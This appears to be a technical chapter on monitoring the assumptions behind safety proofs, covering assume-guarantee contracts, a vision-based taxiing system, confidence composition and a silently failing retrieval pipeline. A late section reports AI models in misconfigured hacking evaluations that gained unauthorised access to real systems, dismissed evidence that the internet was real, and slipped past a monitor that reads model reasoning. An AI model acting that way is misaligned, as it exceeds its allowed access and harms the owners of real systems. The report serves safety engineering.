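The predicate guard rechecks an action's conditions just before the action runs. Engineers can check the assumptions behind a proof in the same way. Before deployment, they prove that a component meets its guarantee if its assumptions hold. A monitor then checks those assumptions while the system runs.

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, explain why the second step is necessary. To discharge an assumption is to show that it holds. Engineers can't do this for an assumption about the environment until the environment is fixed, which often happens only at deployment. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore extend the contract A ⇒ G to

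(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ alarm)

A proof shows that a component behaves correctly if its design assumptions hold, and a runtime monitor is meant to check that they hold during operation. Suppose a shop's refund tool assumes that prices are in dollars, and an update to the order database switches them to cents. The proof then guarantees nothing about the tool's behavior, but the monitor should alert the shop's engineers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) counts runtime monitors among the outputs of verification, alongside the proved properties.

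### What the monitor can observe

The second half is harder to achieve than the formula suggests. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up the distance travelled from a list of GPS readings. The program assumes that each line holds a time, a latitude and a longitude, that the coordinates are within their normal ranges, and that the times never decrease. The monitor runs inside the program, so it receives the numbers only after a standard library has read them. The researchers considered two versions of the program and two changes to its input.

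| Change | Version that reads number by number | Version that reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor adds an altitude to each reading | Wrong distance, but very likely an alarm | Correct distance |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct distance | Wrong distance and no alarm |

In the last case, the program reads the first point and ignores the rest. Every number it reads is within range, so the monitor raises no alarm. Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues verify only that valid input never triggers an alarm, which doesn't ensure that invalid input will always trigger one. They suggest ending the input with a count of the readings, so the program can detect when some are missing.

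### A plane that steers by camera

Boeing's experimental taxiing system is a more demanding example. A camera on the plane photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead, the plane moves, and the camera takes another picture. The system's two safety properties are that the plane stays within 8 metres of the centre line and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

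Proving these properties for the whole system would require a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take, in any light or weather. Two studies from 2023 avoid this by leaving the camera and the network out of the proof.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both with measured error rates. They divided the plane's possible positions into five distance bands and three headings, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. For a true position s and an estimate e, the probability that the network reports e is

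α(s, e) = images of s that the network reads as e / all images of s

For example, when the plane was heading roughly straight, the network classified its heading correctly in 67.5% of images, as left in 30.4%, and as right in 2.1%.

Combining these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the plane's movement gives a Markov chain, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates the chance that the plane reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

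The first two steps can be worked out by hand. Suppose the plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. The published error rates imply a 26.6% chance that the controller wrongly turns right. If it does, the plane is then to the right of the line and heading right, and there is a 3.7% chance that the controller turns it further right, which breaks the heading limit. Multiplying the two gives about a 1% risk of breaking the limit on the right. The risk on the left is negligible because the network recognises a left heading much more reliably.

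Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's internal activations for patterns associated with large errors. If the guard finds one, the system takes another picture. After a fixed number of failures in a row, the system aborts or enters a fail-safe mode. The guard passed 82.1% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 65.8% for distance, up from 62.4%. By the same calculation as above, the two-step risk falls from about 1.0% to 0.4%.

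This analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that the mix of images stays the same in operation. An error that never occurred in the test images gets a probability of zero. The analysis also assumes that successive images fail independently, which puts the chance of aborting at any one step at about 3 in 100 million with a limit of ten failures. But in fog, an image taken just after a rejected one would probably fail too, so the real system could abort much more often.

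### Deriving what the network must do

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, took a worst-case approach. Let M₁ be the controller and the plane's movement, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the two safety properties. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system containing M satisfies P if it satisfies A. The proof uses this rule:

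If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

where M₁ ‖ M₂ is the two parts running together. The researchers first checked that the system is safe if the network is always right. They then let the network report anything at all, and an algorithm removed every sequence of reports that could lead to an unsafe state. The sequences left over form the *weakest assumption*, the least restrictive condition on the network that still ensures safety. The calculation doesn't use the network, so the result doesn't depend on the weather in the pictures or on how the network was trained.

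In the simplest version, the plane can be left of the line, near it or right of it. Suppose it starts near the line and a report makes the controller turn right. The plane is now right of the line and heading right, and in this model another step straight ahead or to the right is unsafe. The assumption then allows only reports that make the controller turn left. This assumption has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the plane can reach, while M₁ has 99. A much finer version with 303 possible reports has 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate.

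The second condition of the rule is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu calls proving this difficult and perhaps impossible, and proposes monitoring it instead. The monitor checks each report against the assumption and puts the system into a safe state if the report violates it. In a PRISM model, the monitored system never broke either safety property.

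The monitor calculates the plane's position from its starting position and the commands, without observing the true position. This is possible because each command moves the plane in exactly one way in the model. The guarantee therefore holds whatever errors the network makes, but only if the model of the plane's movement is exact. If a gust of wind pushed the real plane sideways, the monitor would be tracking the wrong position and might not raise an alarm.

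| | Measured error rates | Derived assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the camera and network with | Probabilities from 11,108 images | Any reports that the assumption allows |
| Result | A probability of becoming unsafe | No unsafe state while the assumption holds |
| Check in operation | Is the network likely to be wrong about this image? | Is this sequence of reports allowed? |
| Main unchecked assumption | Real images resemble the test images | The plane moves exactly as modelled |

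Both proofs leave out obstacles and other aircraft, and the monitored guarantee also requires a safe state that the plane can reach in time. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the plane will make progress. As the run gets longer, the chance that the monitor has stopped the plane approaches 1, although it rises more slowly with a more accurate network. In the simplest version, the monitor intervenes only when the next command would break a safety property, so these stops result from the network's errors rather than an overcautious monitor.

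Newer methods have a similar gap between the model and reality. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of what the camera would show, so it has to measure how closely the model's images match real test data.

Pasareanu lists how to derive assumptions for language models as an open question. The derivation needs a finite list of possible reports and a model of what each one leads to. A free-text summary from the shop's database agent provides neither, but a reply limited to an order number and a price range might provide both.

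### When the monitor is unsure

Some assumptions can't be observed directly, such as whether a vehicle moves as its equations predict. A monitor can then only estimate the probability that the assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates in three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe if a stated combination of assumptions holds.
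2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that the assumption holds about 80% of the time when the monitor reports 80% confidence.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs into one estimate that the proof still applies.

If a safety proof relies on two independent assumptions, and the monitors give confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 that they hold, the confidence that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This may underestimate the probability that the system is safe, since the system may stay safe after an assumption fails. The proof guarantees safety when both assumptions hold, so 0.72 can overestimate the probability of safety by at most as much as it overestimates the probability that both hold.

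Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the reported confidence and how often the system was safe.

| System | First monitor | Second monitor | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 28.5 | 24.1 | 12.9 |
| Underwater vehicle | 11.1 | 23.9 | 10.7 |

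Multiplying the monitors' confidence values helped a lot for the car, but for the underwater vehicle it was barely better than using the first monitor alone. In the worst range of confidence values, the product still overstated safety by about 18 points for both systems. An operator who wants to switch to a backup controller when confidence falls below 90% should allow for errors of this size.

### A retrieval pipeline that failed for eleven days

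All these monitors depend on someone having written the assumption down. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a failure in which the important assumption went unchecked. The system was a retrieval pipeline, where a retriever finds documents relevant to a question and a generator, a language model, uses them to write an answer. Its F1 score, a measure of answer quality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for eleven days.

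The retriever represents questions and documents as lists of numbers called embeddings, and selects the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Rebuilding the document index changed how the system normalised these embeddings. After that, 40% of the retrieved documents were irrelevant, and the generator wrote fluent but wrong answers from them. Every health check passed because they covered only each component's speed, error rate and availability.

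In contract terms, the generator assumed that the documents were relevant, but the health checks tested only whether the retriever returned documents on time. Paul and Nandy propose a gate between the two components that requires the average similarity score of the retrieved documents to exceed a threshold (0.62 in their experiments). The gate would have caught a second case they describe, in which a scheduled job switched the index, but not the questions, to a new embedding model. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the fault lasted nine days, until a user complained.

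It is less certain that the gate would have caught the eleven-day failure, because the scores may have shifted less. Cosine similarity, the usual similarity measure, also ignores the length of embeddings, so a gate that recalculated it wouldn't detect a change in length alone. A more direct check would run questions with known relevant documents after every rebuild, and keep the old index if too few of those documents were retrieved. Checking the answer against the retrieved documents wouldn't have been enough, because an answer can agree with documents that are irrelevant to the question.

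Silent degradation seems to be common. Paul and Nandy classify 51% of 150 production incidents this way, and these incidents took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In their fault-injection tests, quality gates caught 73% of silent degradation and added a median of 120 milliseconds per request. But they ran these tests on a single six-component system with faults they designed themselves, so the 73% may not hold for other systems.

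### Test environments that were not isolated

An assumption can also be false from the start. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability by asking them to break into fictional machines. The models run without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is safe only if the test environment is sealed off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, though the prompts told them they were in a simulation without it. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

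According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing partner knew about the misconfiguration until a review in July. The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic identified in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

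Checking the assumption beforehand would have been far easier. Ordinary code can try to reach an outside address from within the environment and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Because a connection could also open during a test, the company has added a classifier to its own evaluations. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

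Anthropic also changed how it tells the model about the boundary. It recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet" over the claim "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

However, the false claim doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but isolation alone wouldn't have revealed this problem with the models.

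When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three main incidents, one type that reads the model's written reasoning missed the most serious incident. That reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor for an assumption should therefore not rely on a component that may make the same error. A connection test is better evidence of isolation because nothing the model writes can change the result.

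### Replacing a component behind an unchanged interface

Assumptions can also become false when engineers replace a component, as in the nine-day retrieval failure. The new index still accepted questions and returned documents in the same form, so the interface showed no sign of a problem.

The two taxiing studies show how much work a replacement can require.

| Change | Measured error rates | Derived assumption |
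|---|---|---|
| New network | Measure the error rates again, extract new guard rules and repeat the analysis | The proof and monitor remain valid, but the plane may stop more or less often |
| New controller | Repeat the analysis, but keep the error rates if the images for each position stay similar | Derive a new assumption and monitor |

A typical PRISM query takes less than 0.1 seconds, so repeating the probabilistic analysis is much faster than collecting and labelling thousands of new images. If a company expects to update the network often, the derived assumption is probably the better choice because it doesn't depend on the network.

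Contracts can limit the work in a similar way. If the shop's new database agent satisfies a contract that refines the old agent's contract, the refund tool's proof still holds. But an unchanged message format doesn't show that the new agent satisfies the contract. Suppose the old agent replied "unknown" in 1% of lookups, while the new one gives a plausible but wrong price in 1%. Both agents have the same success rate and format, but the refund tool stops when it receives "unknown" and may pay too much when it receives a wrong price.

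After changing the model behind the database agent, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. *Check the agent's guarantee.* If a gate replaces the agent's price with the one in the order table, the shop only needs to confirm that the gate is still in place. If the guarantee rests on measured success rates, the shop must estimate them again.
2. *Check its assumptions.* The new model may, for example, need the customer's name as well as the order number.
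3. *Follow the changes.* If a guarantee has become weaker or an assumption stronger, check each component that relies on the guarantee or has to meet the assumption. If a component's own contract changes as a result, continue from there.
4. *Check the monitors and system-wide requirements.* An alarm threshold chosen for the old model may not suit the new one. Hyperproperties also need a new check, because refinement doesn't preserve them.

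A replacement tool may also have new abilities, such as issuing gift cards, and the shop has to put these behind its existing gates.

In *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler proposes *seam contracts* to track such dependencies. Each contract specifies the data that crosses an interface, a versioned set of rules and assumptions, a monitor, and a record of past decisions. The data can include a timestamp, a confidence score and the version of the model that produced it. When a component changes, links between the contracts identify which tests, monitors and other components need rechecking.

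Schuler considers such limited re-verification justified only if the relevant assumptions stay the same, or if engineers record every change and trace it through the links. If the model's errors change, broader testing may still be necessary even when the format stays the same. The proposal is a research plan that Schuler has not yet evaluated, so it is unclear how many problems these limited checks would miss.

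The links also can't include assumptions that nobody wrote down. To look for these, the shop could run the old and new agents on the same requests for a while, letting only the old one affect refunds. If their answers differ in a way that no contract covers, such as the order of a customer's purchases, engineers can check whether another component depends on the old behavior.
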